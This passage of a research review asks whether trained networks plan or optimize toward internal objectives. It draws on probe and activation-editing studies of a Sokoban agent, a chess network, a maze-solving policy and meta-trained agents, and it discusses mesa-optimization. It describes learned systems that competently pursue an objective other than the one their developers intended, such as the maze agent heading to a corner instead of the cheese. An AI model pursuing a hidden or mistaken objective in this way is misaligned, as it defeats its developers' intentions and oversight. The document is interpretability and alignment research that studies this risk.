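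*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can read its future actions from its activations, and if editing the activations changes those actions accordingly. To search, the network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the plan with the highest value.

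A network could satisfy one definition without the other. Suppose it builds a single route for a box, detects a wall in the way, and bends the route around it. It has predicted a consequence and revised its plan, which arguably meets Bush and colleagues' definition. But it never chose between competing plans, so Taufeeque and colleagues wouldn't call the process search.

### Reading a plan from the memory of a Sokoban agent

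In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* by Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019). It has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers by combining them with those of neighboring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The agent runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million steps of reinforcement learning, Bush and colleagues' agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

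They guessed that the agent plans square by square and probed for two concepts:

- Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square.
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square.

Each concept has five possible values, namely the four directions and "never". The labels come from what the agent did later in the episode. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers for one square and have 160 parameters, so they can't do much computation of their own.

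Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most instances of a class and raises few false alarms. For Box Push Direction, probes that read a 3×3 patch of memory scored about 0.92 to 0.94 on each of the four directions, in every layer. Baseline probes that read the same patch of the visible board scored 0.40 to 0.42. The network must therefore have computed something about its future that isn't obvious from nearby squares. This comparison doesn't show that the computation was planning, because memory can contain information from the whole board and the baseline probes read only nine squares.

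Probes that read a 3×3 patch of memory did hardly better than probes that read a single square, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square where it applies. To test whether the network stores a list of moves in order, such as left, left, up, the researchers trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than a baseline, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes. The plan is therefore more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. It shows where each box should go, but not which box the agent will push first.

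### How the routes develop

Bush and colleagues decoded the map after each tick to watch plans form. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its access to another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the agent planned to push two boxes to one target and then redirected one of them. The researchers take these corrections as signs that the network evaluates its plans, and describe the process as parallel bidirectional search.

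Bush and colleagues designed the levels in these examples to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often such corrections occur. They also ran a more demanding test, in which the levels changed during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched in three examples but kept the longer route in two. A network that compared all available routes before every move should have switched each time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

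### Forcing the agent to take the longer route

To test whether the map guides behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction to the square where the long route begins. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

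| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In their examples, the map decoded after the edit contained a complete new route. This is better evidence of a plan than a change in only the next move would be.

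The random vectors' success rates for the agent's route varied so much that, in layer 3, at least one of the five sets must have worked in more than half of the levels. Disrupting the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way, whatever the vector represents. The result for the box's route in layer 3 is the clearest, because random vectors almost never worked there.

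### What the agent does with extra time

Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before they start. Bush and colleagues showed that the agent's plan improves during this time. When they made their agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes predicted its later behavior more accurately as the ticks passed.

They then built levels that required a known amount of foresight. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To do the same, it needed to wait two steps at length 10 and three at length 14. That is about one extra step for every four squares,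 as one would expect if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first move, and the decoded plans showed routes growing this way. A fixed habit of avoiding corridor entrances wouldn't need more time for longer corridors.

Over the first 50 million steps of training, versions of the agent with more readable plans also gained more from five steps of waiting. This correlation is weaker evidence than the corridor experiment because many abilities improve together during training.

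Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for about 2 billion steps and found that six steps of waiting raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. They also noticed that the agent sometimes gains time early in a level by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each move reduces its reward by 0.1. When they made it wait six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began (an F1 of 51%, against 68% at comparable moments) and then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times.

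The rewards explain why training would favor this behavior. Ignoring discounting, walking in a six-step circle reduces the agent's reward by 0.6, and finishing a level earns a bonus of 10. The circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by 6 percentage points, or by less if the agent would otherwise waste moves in an unsolvable level. The agent need not represent that it is taking a break, and a probe for whether it was currently walking in a circle had an F1 of only 31%.

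### A plan without evidence of search

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the network has a plan, using harder levels than those Bush and colleagues built for their edits. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the planned direction for a box, the agent's action changed as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. Many failures occurred because the new direction would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, such as against a wall. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

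Editing the agent's own planned direction worked only 20.7% of the time by the same generous measure, compared with over 90% in Bush and colleagues' short-route levels, where the agent had a choice of walking routes to one area. In ordinary levels, the agent mostly walks where it must to push the boxes, so its own planned direction has less effect on its route.

Despite this evidence for a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They had seen it change its plan for a box, but they hadn't found two plans in the network at once or any mechanism for comparing plans by value. They supported this conclusion with two negative results.

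The first comes from probes trained to predict the network's estimate of its future reward. Probes that read a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variance in this estimate, but probes for single squares did worse and showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. The whole-layer probes could have been counting the squares on the agent's planned path, because longer paths bring less reward. These results are only weak evidence against search, because the training labels were the network's value estimates for its current situation, so no probe learned to recognize the value of a rejected plan.

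The waiting time that the agent needed to solve a level was at most weakly correlated with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. But A* expands one position at a time, while the DRC can extend many routes in a single tick, so the network could be searching even if the levels that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for A*.

### Finding the planner in the weights

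Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network, examined its weights, and found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, one for each channel, so a channel is a grid covering the whole board. In a box-movement channel for "right", a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. The three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected each one and identified 59 that carry paths for boxes or for the agent. Of the other 37, some represent targets or the next action, and 21 had no clear interpretation.

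To test these labels, they repeatedly erased the information a group of channels carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, by 41.3% for a random set of 37 path channels, and by 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Long-term plans therefore depend mainly on the path channels, although the others also contribute.

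Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than editing with the earlier probe. Editing the agent-movement channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that pass the next action to the output had the highest success rate, 99.7%, but this is little evidence of planning, because any agent must represent its next action somewhere near the output.

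The researchers then looked at the kernels, the small grids of weights that determine how a value at one square affects nearby squares. A simplified example shows how these kernels can build a route. Six squares in a row are numbered 1 to 6, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The box must move right from each of squares 1 to 4.

1. The network detects the box and activates "right" at square 1. It also detects the target and activates "right" at square 4, the last square from which a push is needed.
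2. A forward kernel copies "right" one square onward, from 1 to 2. A backward kernel copies it from 4 to 3.
3. The two pieces now form one route. A negative signal from the target stops the forward kernel from extending it to squares 5 and 6.

The forward kernel reflects the game's rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Other kernels handle turns, for instance by activating "down" at the square where a push to the right ends. Their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue in a straight line when it can. Together, these kernels act as part of a model of how boxes move, although the designers never supplied one.

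The same kernels can remove a bad route. If there is a wall on square 4, the network puts a negative value in the "right" channel at square 3. The backward kernel passes this value to square 2 and then to square 1, which weakens the plan to go right. A route that begins by going down can then replace it. In effect, the network backtracks by changing the strengths of routes rather than by returning to an earlier position.

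When two routes leave the same square, kernels between the direction channels make each direction suppress the others. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. Both routes were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they zeroed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network therefore holds competing plans at once, at least briefly, which the 2024 study had not found.

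This account also led to a successful prediction. In the 2024 study, the agent failed on zigzag levels of 16×16 squares or more, however long it waited. If it failed because long routes fade before they are complete, stronger extension kernels should help. When the researchers multiplied these kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They also found the extension kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

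### What the two groups still disagree about

Both groups agree that the DRC has a plan that guides its actions and that more computation improves the plan. They disagreed over whether the network chooses among plans by evaluating them. Bush and colleagues inferred evaluation from how the network changes routes that turn out to be infeasible. Taufeeque and colleagues required evidence that the network assigns values to alternative plans, and in 2024 they found none.

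Analysis of the weights resolved much of this disagreement. Taufeeque and colleagues now write that the network implements the bidirectional search that Bush and colleagues observed, and they have shown two routes competing. It is still unsettled whether the quantity the network uses to compare routes counts as their value. The 2025 study argues that the strength of a route resembles a Q-value. Targets strengthen the routes that lead to them, obstacles weaken the routes they block, and the network usually selects the stronger route.

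But a route's strength in the path channels doesn't estimate total reward. Each move reduces the total reward by 0.1, so an estimate would be lower for longer routes, but the strength does not fall with length. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and can then suppress longer ones. The researchers used this timing effect to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Breadth-first search, which explores outward one step at a time, also finds the shortest route by reaching the goal along it first, without scoring routes.

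On this evidence, it is reasonable to call the process search, since it generates alternatives, tests whether they are feasible and settles on one. Under the stricter 2024 definition, it qualifies only if feasibility and speed of connection count as a predicted value. The competition between routes could also explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a new shortcut, since an established route may suppress a shorter new one. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Whether such a planner also has an internal objective is a separate question.

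The two groups aren't fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three papers. But they analyzed separately trained networks, one taking symbols as input and the other colored pixels, so their agreement about the plan itself isn't an accident of one training run.

The architecture helped both networks considerably. Its memory has the same layout as the board, its kernels connect neighboring squares, and its repeated ticks give the network time to extend a route. Some of these features may be unnecessary. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without recurrence, and a probe still predicted its box movements with an F1 of 84.5%. That network built its plan layer by layer within one pass and, as expected, didn't improve it over later steps. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a similar network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. All of these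 networks still process the board with convolutions.

The Sokoban network can store the effect of a push in fixed kernels because a push always has the same effect. If the rules changed between tasks, a meta-trained agent would have to infer them from experience, store them in its activations, and use the stored rules to extend a plan. The Sokoban results don't show that training by reward can produce such a mechanism.

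### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report related findings from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. They studied the network without the search. In positions with a clear best line of play, they replaced the activations on individual squares with activations from a slightly different position. The network's choice of first move depended unusually strongly on squares that would matter only later in the line. Some attention heads carried information from those squares to the squares of earlier moves. A simple probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

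This is causal evidence that future moves influence the present choice. It doesn't show that the network compares several lines, and the selected positions favored deep tactics over ordinary play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, reports that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network sometimes reaches the solution to a puzzle in an early layer and discards it later. So its layers don't simply refine one plan from start to finish, the way the Sokoban agent's ticks often seem to.

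### A meta-trained agent that learns when to imagine

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar's recurrent agent comes closest to showing planning in a meta-trained network. Each episode takes place in a small grid maze with new walls and a hidden goal. The agent receives the wall layout as input but must find the goal by exploring. After reaching the goal, it restarts from a random square and tries to return as often as possible within 20 seconds of simulated time, so it must remember the goal's location in its hidden state.

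At each step, the network either moves, which takes 400 milliseconds, or requests a rollout, which takes 120. A rollout is a sequence of imagined moves drawn from the network's own policy. The network then receives the imagined moves as input, together with a signal showing whether they reached the goal. Because a rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, it is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average.

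The agent learned from reward when this trade was likely to be good. It requested more rollouts when it was far from the goal, and people given the same task took longer to think in those situations too. It also learned to use the results, becoming more likely to take the first move of an imagined route that reached the goal and less likely to take the first move of one that failed. Jensen and colleagues compare this with a policy-gradient update, a standard training method that makes successful actions more probable, but here the hidden state changes while the weights stay fixed.

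The agent meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning because it forms sequences of actions, receives predictions of where they lead, and changes its choices in response. But the designers supplied much of the planner. They created the rollout action, set the time it takes and its maximum length, had the agent's policy choose the moves, and gave the agent the outcome in a form it could use. They also trained the agent to predict its next location and the goal's location. The agent learned to make those predictions, choose moves, decide when to request a rollout, and respond to the result.

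The Sokoban agent learned its own way of extending and rejecting routes, but in a game with fixed rules. Jensen and colleagues' agent adapts to a new maze and goal, but it was given a procedure for imagining routes, called rollouts. Researchers can see every rollout it requests, whereas finding the Sokoban agent's plan took probes and an analysis of its weights. Counting rollouts would miss any planning that the network does in its hidden state between them. To find that planning, researchers would need to probe for future moves when the agent hasn't requested a rollout, then edit the representations of those moves and check whether the agent's route changes.

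## Whether these mechanisms are optimization toward an internal objective

Jensen and colleagues' agent simulates routes before it moves, and the Sokoban network extends several routes and drops the bad ones. Whether either network optimizes toward an internal objective depends on the definition of optimization, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Researchers use at least three definitions, and the same network may count as an optimizer under one but not another.

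### Search, loss reduction and goal-directed behavior

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

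The mesa-objective matters most outside training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to red objects would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and a red object that isn't a door, it would competently find its way to the red object. Someone could predict this from the mesa-objective but not from the training reward alone.

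von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, apply the term mesa-optimization to a different process. They trained transformers to predict the next vector s in a sequence, and proposed that the network fits a linear model Φ to the sequence as it reads it. Fitting Φ means reducing the loss

L(Φ) = ½ Σₖ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²,

which depends only on the sequence so far. If the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.25, then Φ is a single number. At Φ = 0 the loss is 0.156 and its gradient is −0.625. A gradient step of size 0.4 moves Φ to 0.25, which lowers the loss to 0.039, and the network predicts 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for the next number. Further steps would bring Φ towards 0.5 and the prediction towards 0.125.

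After training, networks with a single layer of linear attention carried out one such step almost exactly. Standard transformers with three and seven layers made nearly the same errors as three and seven steps of a faster version of the algorithm. The researchers had tuned that version's settings for accuracy, not to match the networks. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the training data, training a one-layer linear transformer produces a network that performs one gradient step on a least-squares problem. Recovering the true process behind the sequences requires a stronger condition, so a network can optimize in this sense and still get the wrong answer.

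MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, set the mechanism aside. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. For an objective U, they model an agent that pursues U with some level of competence β and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the model's advantage over random guessing at the best value of β:

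MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/number of possible actions))].

π_β(action) is the probability that the model gives to each action the system actually takes. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, whether it plans its route or follows a fixed habit.

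### Selection and control

In response to Hubinger and colleagues, *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay on an AI alignment forum, divides optimization into two types. A selection process, such as training a network's weights, can try any candidate, evaluate it, and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, can take only one path through the world, so each of its actions counts. It doesn't need to represent its objective explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires search, so it covers selection but not control.

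The essay classes the multi-armed bandit as a control problem, even though pulling an arm doesn't change the arms, because the outcome of every pull counts, including those the agent makes while learning. A meta-trained bandit agent is therefore a controller produced by a selection process, outer training. Whether it is also an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether it runs a selection process internally, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of moves before playing one.

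Controllers can be sophisticated without any search. According to the essay, a guided missile might use a simple model of the world to track its target and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternative courses. The angle calculation that Fang and Rajan propose for their maze network would work in much the same way.

### Applying the definitions to five mechanisms

The table applies each definition to the mechanisms that researchers have studied most closely. It includes the Sokoban agent, which isn't meta-trained, because the evidence of search is strongest for that agent. The last column gives judgments based on the networks' performance, not calculated MEG scores.

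| Mechanism | Searches with an explicit objective | Reduces a loss defined on its context | Behaves as a goal would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking in recurrent bandit agents | Not shown | Only on a loose reading | Yes, for reward |
| In-context TD in small transformers | No | Reduces value error, but not by gradient descent on a loss | Not for reward |
| Maze navigation by Fang and Rajan's transformer | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, for reaching the reward |
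| TD-like signals in Llama | Not shown | Possible, but the update rule is untested | Yes, in the two-step task |
| Route planning in the Sokoban agent | Partly | Not shown | Yes, for solving levels |

Most of these networks behave as if they have a goal because training made them good at their tasks. The TD evaluator is the exception because its output has no effect on the rewards, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has a MEG of zero for any objective it can't affect. The evaluator might still score well for the objective of giving accurate estimates. The score depends so much on the objective that every deterministic system gets the maximum for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the states an agent reaches.

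Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse's behavior in one maze may fit several goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any piece of cheese, or ending its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. The same problem arises in Sokoban, where "put the boxes on the targets" and "finish the level" predict identical moves. The measure can still rule out candidate goals, though, and a new environment can distinguish goals that predict the same behavior in the old one.

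The loss-based definition has a different weakness, which is that its answer depends on how strictly we read it. After w wins and l losses, the bandit player's estimate (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) is exactly the value of p that minimizes

−(w + 1) log p − (l + 1) log(1 − p).

A program that only counts outcomes and divides will reach this minimum without calculating the loss or its gradient. If reaching the minimum is enough to make something an optimizer, then almost any good estimator is one. A stricter definition that counts only gradient steps would exclude TD learning, because its update isn't the gradient of any loss.

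Even von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer network can be described more simply. When Φ starts at 0, one gradient step gives the same prediction as adding up the past outcomes, each weighted by how similar the situation before it was to the present one. In the example, this sum is 0.4 × (0.5 × 1 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.0625. Whether to call that learning by optimization or a weighted sum is a matter of taste. The deeper networks are harder to describe as a weighted sum, because their predictions, as measured by linear probes, improve from layer to layer, as they should if the network is gradually fitting a model.

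A network that chooses actions normally ends with a layer that gives each possible action a number, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest number. If the search-based definition counted this as search, an image classifier would be an optimizer too, because it scores every label. Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers in general are not optimizers. Their example of a network that does optimize is TreeQN, a Q-learning agent that searches a tree of predicted future states while it computes its action values. So an optimizer in their sense must evaluate its candidates by some criterion, not just assign them numbers.

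### Why reducing value error differs from seeking reward

A policy evaluator succeeds when its estimates are accurate, whether the values are high or low. On the two-state chain, the correct estimates are 0.9 and 1. If the final reward dropped to 0, TD learning would lower both estimates to 0 and be just as successful, because nothing in its update favors a chain with higher reward.

The two objectives can lead to opposite actions. Suppose an agent can enter a room that always pays 0 or a room that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. It would enter the first room if it chose actions to minimize its prediction errors, because it can predict that payoff perfectly, and the second if it chose actions to maximize reward, because that room pays 5 on average.

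A control algorithm connects value estimation to reward by adding a rule that favors actions with high estimated values. The agent then uses the estimates to score actions, so reducing their errors helps it earn more reward. In Liang and Lai's experiments, a program outside the transformer applied this rule, and the transformer only corrected the estimates. The combined system sought reward, mostly because of the outside program.

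This also limits what the Llama experiments show. Llama earned less reward when Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature that resembles a TD error, so the feature helps it choose well. But a network can need a signal to earn reward without that signal being the criterion by which it compares its options, just as a heating system needs a thermometer that only measures the temperature.

### How a stored policy can act like an optimizer

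Outer training can compare plans in advance and leave only the resulting rule in the weights, as in the two-pull example. This can also work for longer tasks. In a two-armed bandit with 20 pulls, only 8,855 combinations of win and loss counts for the two arms can arise before a pull, so an agent could play Bayes-optimally by counting outcomes and looking up the best arm in a stored table. Like the bottle cap, this agent would be the product of a search it did not perform itself.

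MEG can't distinguish this agent from one that plans. In the two-pull example, the Bayes-optimal policy scores 2 × log 2 = 1.39, the highest possible score for two choices between two arms, regardless of how the agent computes the policy.

The two agents may behave differently when the objective changes. Suppose an experimenter announces that each win on arm 1 now subtracts a point. A planner that represents its objective separately from its beliefs could keep the same beliefs, replace the objective, and work out a new policy. The lookup agent would keep pulling arm 1 whenever the old table recommended it. But this test only works if training never included such announcements. Otherwise, outer training could have stored a second table for the new payoffs, and switching to it would look the same as replanning. Researchers therefore look for direct evidence that a goal has its own representation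 inside the network, and try to change it there.

### Editing the target of a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed attempt of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in 100,000 mazes. The network was not meta-trained. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

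Mini and colleagues first checked whether the network's choice between the cheese and the corner was predictable, using about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separate at some square. Always guessing "cheese" was right in 71.4% of mazes. A model that used three distance measurements was right in 82.4%, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the network wasn't only comparing route lengths. They conclude that it pursues different goals in different contexts. We could also describe the behavior as one rule, "go to the cheese if it is close, otherwise go to the corner", and the data don't favor either description.

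They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out like the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye that had high activations at the cheese's location. To check this, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred action at the point where the routes separate changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The 40% isn't a success rate, because the same action may be right for both locations. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information.

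In the main experiment, Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position in its channel. The edit didn't work for every location, and it worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the agent's usual path to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues calculated the probability that the agent takes each correct step on the direct route to a chosen square, averaged geometrically along the route. In 13×13 mazes, the mean over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Errors accumulate over a route, so the chance of following a ten-step route without a wrong move is only 1.3% at 0.647 per step and 2.6% at 0.695. The agent can recover from a wrong move, so it may reach the square more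 often than that. But they removed the cheese for these measurements, so the edited location had no real cheese to compete with.

Moving the actual cheese to a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of these edits did, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels.

### What partial redirection shows

The experiment shows that the network represents the location of its target, the cheese, separately enough that someone can change it without changing the rest of the maze. Later layers use this location to choose actions, including for many positions that the cheese never occupied in training. A network that had only memorized moves for particular mazes wouldn't respond this way.

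It is less clear that the edit changed a goal. The edited channels represent where the cheese is, so the edit resembles making the network misperceive the cheese's location. The network may still treat cheese as worth reaching, and that criterion may be spread through the weights of the later layers.

Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it made no difference. If the vector controlled the value the network assigns to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction, unless the attraction was already at its maximum. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the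 corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

Redirection also doesn't show how the network navigates to the new location. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The network might search for that route, extend it backward from the target, or use some rougher rule. The edit changes the input to whichever process the network uses, so it would succeed with any of them.

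In later experiments, Bush and colleagues steered the Sokoban agent onto a longer route, and it could still solve the level. They could therefore change the network's plan without changing its goal. However, they repeated the edit to the short route at every step, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would have returned to that route on its own. A stronger demonstration would edit the representations of both the goal and the plan in one network. Changing the goal should make the network form a new plan, while changing the plan should leave the goal intact.

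Rajcic and Søgaard describe work in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether it was trained with sparse or dense feedback. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as a mark of goal-directedness. Even a perfect such classifier wouldn't identify the network's goal or provide a way to edit it.

### The case for internal optimization

The argument for calling some of these networks optimizers rests on several findings. The Sokoban agent's plan improves while the agent stands still with frozen weights, so the improvement must come from computation at run time. Bush and colleagues also show the agent forming plans in levels unlike those in training, including levels with extra boxes and targets and even levels with no agent on the board. A stored table of answers would explain this poorly. In Llama, value-like signals affect how well the model chooses,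 and editing the target location represented inside the maze network redirects the agent. Researchers have found plans, evaluations and targets inside networks and shown that each influences behavior.

One reply is that these findings come from different networks. Llama has the value-like signals, but no one has shown that it uses them to compare plans. The cheese network has an editable target, but how it finds routes is unknown. Combining these parts into one optimizer assumes that a single network has them all, which still has to be shown. Only the Sokoban agent comes close.

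Gradual improvement doesn't prove search either. To find the square root of 2, a calculator can start with x = 1 and repeatedly replace x by ½(x + 2/x), which gives 1.5, then 1.417, and soon 1.41421. Each step makes the answer more accurate, but the calculator never has more than one candidate. This objection is much weaker for the Sokoban agent, because Taufeeque and colleagues found two routes active at once and saw one suppress the other.

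Meta-trained agents themselves provide less support. Hubinger and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. But Duan and colleagues measured how much reward their agents earned, and a stored policy could earn the same amount. Ritter and colleagues' agents are a better example because they seem to have learned something like value iteration. However, their design made planning easier to learn, as did the design of Jensen and colleagues' agent.

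### The case against

The main argument against calling these mechanisms optimization toward an internal objective is that no one has found a network in this group that represents an objective and uses it to give alternative plans separate scores. Bush and colleagues present evidence that the Sokoban agent evaluates plans, but they describe that evidence as qualitative. In Taufeeque and colleagues' account, the agent tends to choose short routes because they connect first. The preference for short routes therefore exists only in how activity spreads across the board, and no part of the network seems to represent "fewer moves are better".

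A defender of internal optimization can answer that this asks for too much. Ordinary gradient descent can minimize a loss without calculating its value, because each step needs only the gradient. Similarly, a network could choose short routes without representing their length. This is a fair point about the word "optimize", but it drops Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the system represent its objective explicitly. It also weakens the reason for that requirement, which was that we could use an explicit objective to predict what the network would do in new situations. An objective that exists only in the dynamics may change when the dynamics change. For example, when Taufeeque and colleagues altered the timing of the competition, the agent chose the longer route.

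Under the search-based definition, the evidence currently leans against saying that meta-trained agents without a built-in planning procedure optimize toward an internal objective. Behavior that looks like planning in these agents often has a simpler explanation, and analyses of their internal states haven't found candidate plans. I think the case is mixed for the Sokoban agent, which searches among routes, but with only weak evidence that it uses an explicit objective to do so.

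Finding that a network is not an optimizer under this definition doesn't settle the practical concern behind it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. They assume that a system's coherent objective would come from search, but admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The cheese network suggests that it may not be necessary. The network can cross an unfamiliar maze towards the top-right corner and bypass the cheese its developers wanted it to reach, and so far there is no evidence that it searches.
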